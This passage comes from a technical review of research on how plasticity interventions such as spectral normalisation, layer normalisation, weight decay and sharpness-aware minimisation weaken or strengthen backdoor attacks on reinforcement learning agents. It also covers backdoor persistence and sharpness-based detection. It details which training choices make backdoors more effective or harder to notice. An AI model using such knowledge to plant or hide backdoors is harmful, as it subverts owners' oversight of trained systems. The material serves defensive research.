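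*Continual backpropagation*, which Ma and colleagues also left out, replaces a few neurons at a time throughout training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that standard networks eventually do no better than shallow ones if they keep learning new tasks. Continual backpropagation addresses this problem, and in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* it fully maintained plasticity on two series of image tasks.

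It chooses neurons by a measure of usefulness that is roughly

$$u_i=|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

the size of a neuron's output times the total size of its outgoing weights. ReDo ignores the outgoing weights. In the lander example, the trigger neuron has an average output of 0.004 and a weight of 4, so its usefulness is 0.016. An ordinary neuron has 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The large weight gives the trigger neuron some protection, but it would still be first in line for replacement.

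The result could reverse in a network of tanh neurons. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) redefines usefulness for such networks to favour neurons that are far from saturation, since these have more room to change. A trigger neuron that stays near zero on ordinary states would count as useful, and continual backpropagation would tend to keep it.

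## Normalisation and weight decay

Spectral normalisation, layer normalisation and weight decay constrain a network's weights or signals throughout training instead of resetting or clipping them. Ma and colleagues propose that these methods make a backdoor share connections with the ordinary task, so further training keeps disrupting it. In their two most notable results, spectral normalisation weakened attacks on fully trained agents in classic control with almost no loss in task performance, and layer normalisation weakened attacks on robots during initial training. There is little evidence that shared connections caused either result.

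### How each method works

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced spectral normalisation to stabilise the training of image generators. It divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value $\sigma(W)$, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input:

$$\bar W=\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}.$$

Suppose a layer has two inputs, an ordinary sensor reading and the reading that carries the trigger:

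$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sigma(W)=5,\qquad \bar W=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The division reduces the effect of a change of 1 in the trigger reading from 5 to 1. It also reduces the effect of the same change in the ordinary reading from 1 to 0.2, so the trigger still counts five times as much. Some CartPole triggers use a false value of 100, and after the division this produces an output of 100, which is still extreme.

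Normalisation matters more as training continues. Without it, the attacker's rewards could raise the trigger's weight from 5 to 10 and double the response to the trigger. With normalisation, the same increase leaves the response at 1 but halves the ordinary reading's effect to 0.1. The agent then does worse on the ordinary task, and the updates from that task work against the increase.

Miyato and colleagues' limit on a network's sensitivity holds only if every layer is normalised. Ma and colleagues describe spectral normalisation as constraining the whole policy network, but they appear to have normalised only its first layer. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that normalising some layers does not consistently make a network less sensitive to its inputs, while normalising all of them harms the agent. They recovered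 the method's benefits by rescaling the gradients alone. Spectral normalisation might therefore affect a backdoor by changing how the network learns, without limiting its response to the trigger.

Layer normalisation acts on the signals inside the network. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives the standard formula, which uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of a layer's $d$ signals for a single state (*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026)):

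$$\hat x_j=\frac{x_j-\mu}{s},\qquad y_j=\gamma_j\hat x_j+\beta_j.$$

The network learns the scale $\gamma_j$ and the shift $\beta_j$. If four neurons have signals of 1, −1, 1 and 19, with the trigger causing the 19, normalisation changes them to −0.49, −0.74, −0.49 and 1.72. If the trigger caused a signal of 1,900 instead, the last value would rise only to 1.73. In a layer of $d$ neurons, no normalised signal can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$, which is about 7.9 for 64 neurons. A trigger therefore can't overwhelm the layer through size alone, but it can still produce an unusual pattern across the neurons.

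Researchers don't fully understand why layer normalisation helps learning. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) calls the precise reasons "mysterious". *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) attributes most of the gain from normalisation layers to dividing by $s$ rather than subtracting the mean.

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss:

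$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

The penalty favours many small weights over one large one. In the earlier lander example, a backdoor could use one weight of 4, whose square is 16, or sixteen weights of 0.25, whose squares add up to 1. But Ma and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00001, so the difference in the penalty is only 0.000075. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.0003, the penalty alone would shrink a weight by about 3% over ten million updates.

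Their optimiser, Adam, complicates this because it divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. If that gradient includes the weight decay penalty, a weight that receives almost no other gradient can shrink much faster. For example, a weight of 4 could lose most of its value in about 13,000 updates. This might happen to a backdoor's weights once triggers stop appearing. While poisoning continues, triggered states keep supplying gradients that can hold the weights in place.

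### Results at both stages

Each cell gives the attack success rate, then benign task performance, averaged over the four attacks.

| Stage and method | Classic control | Physics control | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training: none | 0.698 / 0.971 | 0.608 / 0.965 | 0.595 / 0.867 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.676 / 0.951 | 0.533 / 0.962 | 0.569 / 0.820 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.720 / 0.897 | 0.517 / 0.996 | **0.455** / 0.846 |
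| Weight decay | 0.695 / 0.980 | 0.606 / 0.985 | 0.502 / 0.834 |
| After training: none | 0.736 / 1.000 | 0.234 / 1.000 | 0.178 / 0.745 |
| Spectral normalisation | **0.631** / 0.988 | 0.243 / 0.998 | 0.157 / 0.565 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.729 / 0.912 | 0.178 / 1.000 | 0.125 / 0.568 |
| Weight decay | 0.720 / 1.000 | 0.225 / 1.000 | 0.124 / 0.603 |

The most convincing result is for spectral normalisation after training in classic control. The success of all four attacks fell, by 0.060 to 0.134, and the agents kept 98.8% of their benign performance. Weight clipping reduced attack success slightly more, but with a much larger loss of benign performance.

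In the physics tasks, spectral normalisation made little difference after training. Ma and colleagues also ran TrojDRL on these tasks with one to five rounds of power iteration, the procedure that estimates the largest singular value. Attack success ranged from 0.165 to 0.233, compared with 0.184 without spectral normalisation. This test varied only the accuracy of the estimate, so it doesn't show how stronger or weaker normalisation would affect attack success.

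Layer normalisation had the largest average effect of any intervention during initial training. About 70% of the drop in attack success on robots came from SleeperNets, whose success rate fell from 49.3% to 10.7%. TrojDRL and UNIDOOR still succeeded more than 80% of the time. In classic control, attacks became slightly more successful with layer normalisation.

With layer normalisation during initial training, agents lost more than 30% of benign performance in Acrobot and MountainCar, but these losses can't be averages over all four attacks. Losses that large would keep the classic control average below 0.89 even if scores in the other two tasks were perfect, and the published average is 0.897. The losses may come mainly from BadRL, under which the classic control tasks averaged 0.790, compared with at least 0.911 under each of the other attacks.

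After training, all three methods lowered average attack success on robots, but TrojDRL's success rate rose from 0.344 to 0.490 with spectral normalisation and to about 0.40 with the other two. The apparent losses in benign performance mostly disappear when measured against the lower robot baseline of about 0.59.

Weight decay made little difference outside the robot tasks, as its tiny penalty would suggest. However, its published figures have two problems:

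- The averages after training seem to leave out SleeperNets. Ma and colleagues give 0.251 for physics control and 0.163 for robots, but all four attacks together average 0.225 and 0.124, the values in the table. Across the nine tasks, weight decay then lowers attack success by about 6% instead of 2%.
- In physics control, the results for TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets match the baseline to three decimal places at both stages, including the spreads, apart from the baseline's apparent typo for SleeperNets. Even a tiny change to the weights usually alters the course of a reinforcement learning run. Either weight decay had no effect at all in these runs, or the table repeats the baseline figures.

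### Layer normalisation in two multi-agent games

Ma and colleagues used UNIDOOR to attack agents in the two multi-agent games, Predator-Prey and WorldComm. They trained the agents with DDPG or MADDPG, a version of DDPG for several agents that learn together. Each cell again gives attack success, then benign performance.

| Algorithm and stage | Predator-Prey: none | Predator-Prey: layer norm. | WorldComm: none | WorldComm: layer norm. |
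|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, initial training | 0.665 / 0.983 | 0.212 / 1.000 | 0.549 / 0.999 | 0.185 / 1.000 |
| MADDPG, initial training | 0.654 / 0.958 | 0.007 / 0.849 | 0.497 / 1.000 | 0.104 / 1.000 |
| DDPG, after training | 0.405 / 1.000 | 0.417 / 1.000 | 0.499 / 0.950 | 0.469 / 0.991 |
| MADDPG, after training | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.773 | 0.011 / 0.974 | 0.014 / 0.856 |

During initial training, layer normalisation cut attack success by about two thirds or more in every case, far more than in the main experiment. The agents kept perfect benign performance in three of the four cases. Layer normalisation might therefore give real protection to an owner who trains with one of these algorithms.

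After training, layer normalisation made almost no difference. The two MADDPG results can't show an effect on attack success because the attack failed even without layer normalisation, though SAM did raise its success there. The DDPG attacks did work, and layer normalisation barely changed them. Ma and colleagues say that the multi-agent results broadly agree with their main findings. The results do agree on the direction of the effect during initial training, but they don't support the claim that effects are larger after training.

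### Why effective rank rises

Spectral normalisation, weight decay and layer normalisation all gave backdoored agents a higher effective rank than no intervention did. When Ma and colleagues ranked the eight settings from best (1) to worst (8), spectral normalisation averaged 1.81, weight decay 3.15 and layer normalisation 3.23.

Dividing by the largest singular value shrinks all the singular values by the same factor, so it doesn't make the smaller ones relatively more important, contrary to Ma and colleagues' explanation of the first result. In the two-by-two example, the singular values change from 5 and 1 to 1 and 0.2, but the effective rank stays at 1.57. Ma and colleagues also measured the rank in the second-to-last layer, while the normalisation appears to have been in the first.

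Any increase must therefore come from training. Miyato and colleagues show how this can happen. Normalising a layer adds a term to its gradient that can hold back growth in the direction to which the layer responds most. This stops the layer from relying on a single direction. Gogianu and colleagues likewise found that agents without spectral normalisation lost effective rank faster, although they measured the rank of the network's features, not its weights.

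A higher weight rank still doesn't show that the network is more plastic. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that the link between weight rank and plasticity can reverse from one learning problem to another. In the backdoor experiment, weight decay also ranked 6.02 on weight size, worse than no intervention, even though it is meant to keep weights small.

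### Do shared connections weaken a backdoor?

Ma and colleagues base their explanation on how similarly the network learns from different states. For two states $s_i$ and $s_j$, they compute the *normalised gradient product*:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta,s_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,s_j)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta,s_i)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta,s_j)\rVert}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At 1, updates for the two states move the weights in the same direction, and at −1 they move them in opposite directions. At 0, the gradients are orthogonal, so a small update for one state has almost no effect on the loss for the other.

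The published figure shows one case, which Ma and colleagues call typical, with 64 states, one of which contains the trigger. The product between the triggered state and the ordinary states was close to 0 without an intervention and close to 1 with spectral normalisation. They conclude that a backdoor normally uses a few connections of its own, but spectral normalisation makes it share many connections with the ordinary task. Each update for that task then also changes the backdoor, making it harder to keep stable.

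They extend this explanation to layer normalisation and weight decay with less evidence. For layer normalisation, they show that a triggered state's activations became more like those of ordinary states, but this doesn't establish how the gradients relate. For weight decay, they show neither a change in activations nor how the gradients relate. Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation to agents playing 57 Atari games and found weaker correlations between gradients in the games where it helped most. Their agents had no backdoors and used a different algorithm, but the result makes it risky to assume that layer normalisation aligns gradients.

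A product near 1 across all states would also suggest a loss of plasticity rather than health, because it would mean that the gradients are nearly identical for every state. In the theory of Wu and colleagues, a network loses plasticity when the kernel that describes how its updates interact loses rank, and nearly identical gradients would point to such a loss. However, the theory concerns value functions, not policies like the one in the figure.

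### Alignment could also protect a backdoor

Suppose the owner updates the network on ordinary states, with gradient $g_c$ and a small step size $\eta$. Let $L_b$ be a loss that is low when the agent takes the target action in triggered states, and let $g_b$ be its gradient. The update changes this loss to approximately

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c.$$

If both gradients have length 1 and $\eta$ is 0.01, orthogonal gradients leave the backdoor's loss unchanged. Opposed gradients raise it by 0.01, which weakens the backdoor. Aligned gradients lower it by 0.01, so ordinary training strengthens the backdoor.

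Shared connections can still cause instability. If the target action is firing the main engine, an ordinary state where the lander should fire that engine supports the backdoor, while a state where it should do nothing opposes it. The gradient product would then swing between positive and negative during training, so a single value near 1 shows agreement only at the moment it was measured.

Ma and colleagues' own explanation of trigger optimisation also fits poorly with the idea that alignment harms a backdoor. They found that BadRL was less sensitive to interventions when it used an optimised trigger, and suggest that such triggers strengthen the backdoor by reducing conflict between its updates and the ordinary task's. In classic control after training, spectral normalisation lowered BadRL's success by 0.114 with a preset trigger and by 0.081 with an optimised one, though this difference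 is small compared with the spread between results.

The two effects could occur at different times. Sharing connections might make a backdoor harder to establish during poisoning but help it persist afterwards, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues found for gradient compatibility in language-model agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). If so, spectral normalisation would make more attacks fail but make the successful ones harder to remove.

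To test whether spectral normalisation makes backdoors more or less persistent, researchers could plant them in agents with and without it, then select pairs with the same attack success at the end of poisoning. Otherwise, a backdoor might disappear sooner only because it started weaker. They would then train both agents on clean experience, regularly measuring attack success and the dot product of the gradients of the backdoor loss and the ordinary task loss. Attack success should fall faster in the normalised agents if sharing connections with the ordinary task makes a backdoor fragile. If aligned gradients protect the backdoor, attack success should fall more slowly in those agents and the dot product should stay positive.

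Researchers should also turn off normalisation in some of these agents before clean training, by saving the divided weights as ordinary weights. Comparing them with agents that keep normalisation would separate the effect of how the backdoor was stored from the effect of normalisation on clean training.

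## Sharpness-aware minimisation, which strengthened backdoors

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the only intervention that Ma and colleagues found to strengthen backdoors. When they poisoned robot agents that had already been trained, the average attack success rate was 0.178 without SAM and 0.326 with it, and the robots also did better at their ordinary tasks. In classic control, SAM made attacks slightly less successful. They offer a theorem to explain the increase in the robot agents, but it depends on an assumption about the shape of the loss that may not hold in their agents.

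### How SAM works

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

The radius $\rho$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Finding the exact worst point in it would take too long, so SAM approximates it. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights, and move a distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, to $\theta+\rho g/\lVert g\rVert$.
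2. Compute the gradient at that point, go back to the original weights, and update them with this second gradient.

If the radius is small, the second gradient is approximately

$$\tilde g\approx g+\frac{\rho}{\lVert g\rVert}Hg,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. The extra term is largest in the directions where the loss curves most.

Suppose a network has two weights, with a gradient of 0.6 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the gradient has length 1. The loss has a curvature of 50 along the first weight and 1 along the second. With $\rho=0.01$, SAM's first step moves the weights by 0.006 and 0.008. The gradient there is $0.6+50\times0.006=0.9$ for the first weight and $0.8+1\times0.008=0.808$ for the second. SAM has enlarged the gradient by 50% in the sharp direction and 1% in the flat one.

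SAM avoids narrow valleys in the loss. Even at the bottom of one, a small step lands on a steep wall, so the second gradient, computed after that step, is large and the weights keep moving until they reach a wider valley. If a backdoor lies in a sharp direction, SAM enlarges its gradient in the same way.

### Why researchers brought it into reinforcement learning

Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2020 to help networks generalise to new data. In *PLASTIC*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested it as a remedy for plasticity loss in reinforcement learning. They distinguished *input plasticity*, the ability to adapt to new kinds of input, from *label plasticity*, the ability to learn new answers for familiar inputs. To test each separately, they trained one image classifier on data that arrived in 100 portions and another on data whose labels they reshuffled 100 times. SAM clearly helped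 with new inputs but made little difference when the labels changed.

In reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues tested SAM on 26 Atari games with only 100,000 steps of experience per game. SAM raised the average of the middle half of the scores from 0.258 to 0.325, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Periodic resets did slightly better, at 0.343. On 11 simulated control tasks, SAM raised the score from 213 to 278, but the confidence intervals overlapped and resets reached 514.

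These results suggest one way SAM could help an attacker. A trigger is often an input that a trained agent has never received, and SAM helps networks learn from unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers also use SAM to make policies less fragile. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates Lee and Yoon's proof that a policy at a flat maximum of the return also tolerates changes to its actions, if those actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread. *SHAPO* (2026) adapts SAM to safe exploration, where an agent must avoid dangerous actions while learning. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to language models that learn from problems with checkable answers.

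### Results at both stages

Each cell gives the attack success rate, then benign task performance, averaged over the four attacks.

| Stage and method | Classic control | Physics control | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training: none | 0.698 / 0.971 | 0.608 / 0.965 | 0.595 / 0.867 |
| Initial training: SAM | 0.697 / 0.977 | 0.579 / 0.992 | 0.602 / 0.912 |
| After training: none | 0.736 / 1.000 | 0.234 / 1.000 | 0.178 / 0.745 |
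| After training: SAM | 0.684 / 1.000 | **0.295** / 1.000 | **0.326** / 0.814 |

After training, SAM made attacks more successful in the physics and robot tasks, where they had mostly failed. In classic control, where attacks had mostly worked, success fell slightly for all four attacks, by between 0.026 and 0.067.

The size of the overall effect depends on how the results are weighted. SAM raises average attack success after training from 0.438 to 0.478 if the nine tasks count equally, but only from 0.501 to 0.516 if each group counts in proportion to its number of backdoor tasks. The second increase is smaller because more than half of the backdoor tasks are in classic control. "SAM strengthens backdoors" is therefore a fair summary of the results for the harder tasks, but not for the whole experiment.

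The robot results also differ greatly between attacks:

| Attack on robots | Initial training: none | Initial training: SAM | After training: none | After training: SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.974 / 0.720 | 0.951 / 0.963 | 0.344 / 0.722 | 0.778 / 0.804 |
| BadRL | 0.025 / 0.992 | 0.041 / 0.929 | 0.005 / 0.833 | 0.058 / 0.803 |
| SleeperNets | 0.493 / 0.860 | 0.474 / 0.846 | 0.099 / 0.707 | 0.082 / 0.903 |
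| UNIDOOR | 0.888 / 0.897 | 0.941 / 0.909 | 0.264 / 0.716 | 0.384 / 0.745 |

TrojDRL accounts for almost three quarters of the gain after training, and SleeperNets became slightly less successful. TrojDRL's baseline is uncertain because the breakdown by robot averages 0.273 instead of 0.344, but its success more than doubled either way. In that breakdown, TrojDRL without SAM worked on Hopper (0.785) and failed on Reacher (0.034) and Half Cheetah (0.000). Its average with SAM was 0.778, which is possible only if each robot reached at least 0.33, so the attack must have started to work on Reacher and Half Cheetah.

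During initial training, SAM barely changed attack success on robots, but it made TrojDRL much harder to notice. Benign performance rose from 0.720 to 0.963, removing the poor score that might have led an owner to reject the robot, while the backdoor still worked 95% of the time.

SAM may therefore help partly by limiting the damage an attack does to the agent. It did not improve unpoisoned agents, but those already scored close to the maximum. In the poisoned robots, a policy that tolerates disturbed weights and actions could keep walking while the network learns the backdoor. That would explain the better benign performance even if SAM has no special effect on the backdoor's gradients.

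### Other radii and other algorithms

Ma and colleagues used TrojDRL to attack finished agents in the physics tasks, varying SAM's radius. Without SAM, the attack succeeded 18.4% of the time.

| Radius $\rho$ | Attack success | Benign performance |
|---|---|---|
| No SAM | 0.184 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| 0.02 | 0.354 | 0.995 |
| 0.03 | 0.403 | 0.994 |
| 0.04 | 0.355 | 0.997 |
| 0.05 | 0.291 | 0.992 |

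Attack success was higher with SAM at every radius tested, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of radius, but it covers only one attack and two tasks. Weight clipping also strengthened TrojDRL in these tasks, but it clearly reduced benign performance, whereas with SAM the agent flew and walked as well as before.

The multi-agent games provide better evidence that the effect after training isn't specific to PPO. All of these runs used UNIDOOR.

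| Algorithm and stage | Predator-Prey: none | Predator-Prey: SAM | WorldComm: none | WorldComm: SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, initial training | 0.665 / 0.983 | 0.636 / 0.937 | 0.549 / 0.999 | 0.540 / 0.903 |
| MADDPG, initial training | 0.654 / 0.958 | 0.642 / 0.874 | 0.497 / 1.000 | 0.501 / 0.976 |
| DDPG, after training | 0.405 / 1.000 | 0.466 / 0.986 | 0.499 / 0.950 | 0.607 / 0.920 |
| MADDPG, after training | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.171 / 1.000 | 0.011 / 0.974 | 0.212 / 1.000 |

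After training, attack success rose in all four cases. With MADDPG, SAM raised it from almost zero to about 20% without reducing benign performance.

During initial training, SAM barely changed attack success but lowered benign performance in every case, by 0.024 to 0.096. Unpoisoned agents trained with SAM scored a perfect 1.000 in both games with both algorithms, so the drop comes from combining SAM with the attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the backdoor form so quickly that it dominates training before the agent learns its ordinary task. They therefore limit their conclusions about SAM mainly to poisoning after training.

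### The amplification theorem

Ma and colleagues argue that a backdoor creates a sharp direction in the loss, and that SAM boosts the gradient in that direction. Their proof uses an *influence function*, which measures how much an outcome changes when one training example counts slightly more. It makes three assumptions:

- Every triggered state $i$ pushes the weights along the same line. Its gradient is $g_i=\alpha_i u_b$, where $u_b$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $\alpha_i$ is positive.
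- The gradient of the whole batch is $g=\beta_b u_b+r$, with $\beta_b$ positive. The remainder $r$ comes from the ordinary task, is at right angles to $u_b$ and is not zero.
- The backdoor direction is an eigenvector of the batch's average Hessian $\bar H$, with positive curvature: $\bar H u_b=\lambda_b u_b$ and $\lambda_b>0$.

If a triggered state is given a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the batch gradient becomes $g+\varepsilon g_i$. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the update along $u_b$ changes by $-\eta\alpha_i$ per unit of $\varepsilon$.

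With SAM, the extra weight also changes the direction of the first step, $v=g/\lVert g\rVert$, at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{d\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{\lVert g\rVert}\left(g_i-v\,(v^\top g_i)\right).$$

The subtraction is there because SAM's first step always has length $\rho$. A longer batch gradient can turn the step towards the backdoor but can't lengthen it. Multiplying this change by $\rho\bar H$ gives its effect on the second gradient. The total change in the update along $u_b$ is then

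$$-\eta\alpha_i\left(1+\frac{\rho\lambda_b\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}\right).$$

The bracketed term is the amplification factor, which is always greater than 1 under the assumptions. With $\rho=0.01$, $\lambda_b=50$, $\lVert r\rVert=0.8$ and $\lVert g\rVert=1$, it is $1+0.5\times0.64=1.32$.

In the two-weight example, suppose the first weight is the backdoor direction. If a triggered state gains enough influence to raise the ordinary gradient in that direction from 0.600 to 0.610, SAM's gradient rises from 0.900 to about 0.913, an increase roughly 1.3 times as large.

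### The curvature assumption

The result depends on $\lambda_b$. If the loss is flat in the backdoor direction, the factor is 1 and SAM gives the backdoor no advantage. If the curvature there were −50, the factor would be 0.68 and SAM would weaken the backdoor's influence. Some sharpness estimates for these agents were strongly negative, but nothing links those values to the backdoor direction.

Ma and colleagues support the assumption with earlier work that describes backdoors as sharp shortcuts. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue almost the opposite in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They conclude that a stealthy backdoor has to use flat directions of the loss on clean data, because a small change in the weights along a sharp direction harms ordinary predictions and would expose the backdoor. They support this with a toy model.

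Both positions can be right because they concern different data. A direction can be flat for clean states and steep for triggered ones. But the theorem uses the average curvature over a batch, where triggered states are rare. If a batch of 256 states has one triggered state and the others contribute no curvature, an average of 50 requires a curvature of 12,800 at the triggered state. Many batches contain no triggered states, and the theorem does not cover those. Researchers could settle the question by measuring the curvature along the average gradient of triggered states during poisoned training.

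The proof also treats the average Hessian as fixed when the triggered state's weight increases, although that state contributes to the Hessian. If the state's curvature along $u_b$ is positive, including that contribution would make the factor larger, so this simplification doesn't undermine the conclusion.

### What the factor doesn't explain

The proof applies to any state whose gradient lies in a direction of positive curvature, not just backdoored ones. The rare rewarded states in MountainCar could be an example. SAM would favour the backdoor over the ordinary task only if the loss curves more in the backdoor's direction. Otherwise, SAM could amplify both, which would fit the robots' better benign performance.

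The theorem also describes plain gradient descent, whereas Ma and colleagues ran SAM with Adam. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so it would cancel much of a steady amplification but less of an amplification that appeared only in occasional batches.

The radius test only partly fits the formula. With the other quantities fixed, the factor grows in proportion to the radius, but attack success peaked at a radius of 0.03 and then fell. This decline doesn't refute the formula, because the formula is only an approximation for small radii and training with a different radius also changes the curvature.

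The factor grows when $\lVert g\rVert$ and $\lVert r\rVert$ shrink together, which does fit the main results. If both fall to a tenth of their values in the example, the factor rises from 1.32 to 4.2. A finished agent that has little left to learn may have smaller gradients, and SAM strengthened backdoors mainly in finished agents. Ma and colleagues did not report how the gradients differed between the two stages.

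A study of image classifiers offers independent evidence that SAM strengthens backdoors when models are trained on poisoned data. In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a trigger changes each neuron's output. With SAM, the neurons that responded most to the trigger responded even more and had larger weights, while unrelated neurons often responded less.

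Zhang and colleagues use this effect to help defenders, because a stronger backdoor makes the poisoned images in a training set easier to detect. In one test, a standard method caught 32.9% of them after ordinary training and 90.6% after training with SAM. An owner could train a temporary model with SAM, use it to find and remove poisoned data, and then train the final model on the remaining data. No one appears to have tried this with reinforcement learning, where the agent's own behaviour determines what data it collects.

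SAM has the opposite effect when the training data is clean. It shrinks the weights of backdoor neurons, and *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) uses it to remove backdoors.

### Do flat minima make a backdoor last?

Ma and colleagues claim more than their theorem shows when they say that SAM guides a backdoor into a flat minimum, where changes to the weights do little harm. The theorem covers the effect of one state on one update during poisoning. It doesn't show where training ends up, or what happens to the backdoor once triggered states stop arriving.

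The idea has a sound basis for small changes. Suppose the backdoor is fully learned, so that its loss is at a minimum, and clean training then moves the weights a distance $d$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. The backdoor's loss rises by about

$$\Delta L_b\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d^2.$$

With $d=0.1$, the rise is 0.25 at a curvature of 50 but 0.025 at a curvature of 5. Clean training would have to move the weights about three times as far in the flatter valley to cause the same rise. That may not take long, because nothing in clean training stops the weights at the valley's edge.

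SAM flattens the loss on the whole training batch, and triggered states make up a tiny part of that batch. The overall loss can therefore be flat while the loss on triggered states alone is still sharp.

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, tested the idea on image classifiers. They planted the same backdoor with and without SAM, and it worked at least 99.6% of the time in both networks. They then trained both networks on clean images.

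| Clean training afterwards | Attack success if planted without SAM | Attack success if planted with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Mild fine-tuning | 14.1% | 28.6% |
| Stronger fine-tuning | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Learning from a fine-tuned copy | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning with SAM | 2.5% | 99.99% |

SAM doubled how much of the backdoor remained after mild fine-tuning, but most of it was still gone. After stronger fine-tuning, almost nothing remained with or without SAM. The backdoor survived intact only in the last row. Pham and colleagues conclude that SAM on its own makes backdoors more durable "only in some cases". These figures come from one attack on one dataset.

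In theory, too, persistence depends on more than flatness. *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a limit on how much a step of clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor in an image-and-text model, but this protects the backdoor only if its gradient is aligned with the clean gradient and the learning rate is small.

Ma and colleagues report no comparable test on reinforcement learning agents, so their results show only that SAM strengthens backdoors in some fully trained agents, not that it makes those backdoors harder to remove.

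### Sharpness as a warning sign

Ma and colleagues suggested that owners watch for jumps in sharpness during training but did not build a detector, so the error rates of this approach are unknown. Because tasks differ greatly, an owner with a trusted simulator could compare each run with clean runs of the same task.

False alarms are harder to avoid because reinforcement learning agents regularly encounter new situations, which could also make the loss sharper. Most of the other interventions sharpened the loss of backdoored agents, so a change in training method could trigger an alarm by itself.

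Ma and colleagues report that SAM reduced the sharpness caused by backdoors to an average of 2.11% of its former level. A sharpness alarm would therefore probably often fail where SAM helps the attacker most, although no one has tested this. When an attacker poisons a finished agent, the next user never sees the training curve anyway.

That user could still measure the sharpness of the published weights, but without the trigger they could only do so on ordinary states. If Lyons Keenan and colleagues are right that backdoors lie in the flat directions of the loss on those states, the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian would reveal little. However, *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences for image classifiers, found a very sharp loss even on clean images after one attack. It treats sharpness as a good way to tell attacks and defences apart, but says that researchers still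 need to work out how to measure it accurately.

Granziol and Flynn (2025) found in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* that poisoning a simple classifier of handwritten digits barely increased the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights, a measure of sharpness. They also cite earlier work in which attackers edited the weights directly, producing eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller than those of ordinary backdoors. A policy edited with InfrectroRL might escape a sharpness test for the same reason.

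Granziol and Flynn recommend measuring how the loss curves when the *input* changes, because a backdoored network has to react strongly to a small trigger. This measure rose much more in their poisoned classifier. Their reasoning fits a trigger of a few pixels in an image better than it fits many triggers in the 2026 experiment, such as a CartPole reading of 100, because it assumes the input changes only slightly.

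Lyons Keenan and colleagues test individual inputs without setting a threshold on sharpness. They make many small random changes to a network's weights and check whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted inputs. If it doesn't, the network is probably using a different mechanism for that input. Across seven attacks on image classifiers, the method scored 0.93 on a combined measure of detection, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On a robot, it would have to run while the trigger is present and finish in time to stop the target action.

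## Using several interventions together

Developers often build more than one plasticity intervention into the same agent, so Ma and colleagues also attacked agents that used five combinations of interventions. When they poisoned trained robots, attacks succeeded more often under the three combinations that include SAM than under SAM alone, but these combinations produced little or no increase in the classic and physics tasks.

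### Why developers combine interventions

Plasticity loss seems to have several independent causes, and a method that deals with one leaves the others in place. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* proposes a "Swiss cheese model", in which each remedy can address causes that another misses. It favours combining layer normalisation, which keeps a layer's signals in a range where neurons still respond, with weight decay, which stops the weights from growing. Together they dealt with plasticity loss in every classification problem tested. In Atari agents, however, weight decay interfered with learning, so the main reinforcement learning tests used layer normalisation without it.

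Lee and colleagues compared combinations on 26 Atari games. Layer normalisation did not improve the score on its own, but adding it to resets raised the score from 0.343 to 0.396. SAM with resets reached 0.411, and all four of their methods together reached 0.421. Combining methods with similar effects helped less. Layer normalisation and SAM both flatten the loss, and together they scored 0.341, barely more than the 0.325 for SAM alone.

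More recently, Wu and colleagues got their best result on a simulated running humanoid by adding Shrink and Perturb to their own method, which reweights stored samples. But combining interventions can also hurt performance. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that combining resets with layer normalisation did so under sensor noise, although the combination beat resets alone under motor noise.

### The five combinations

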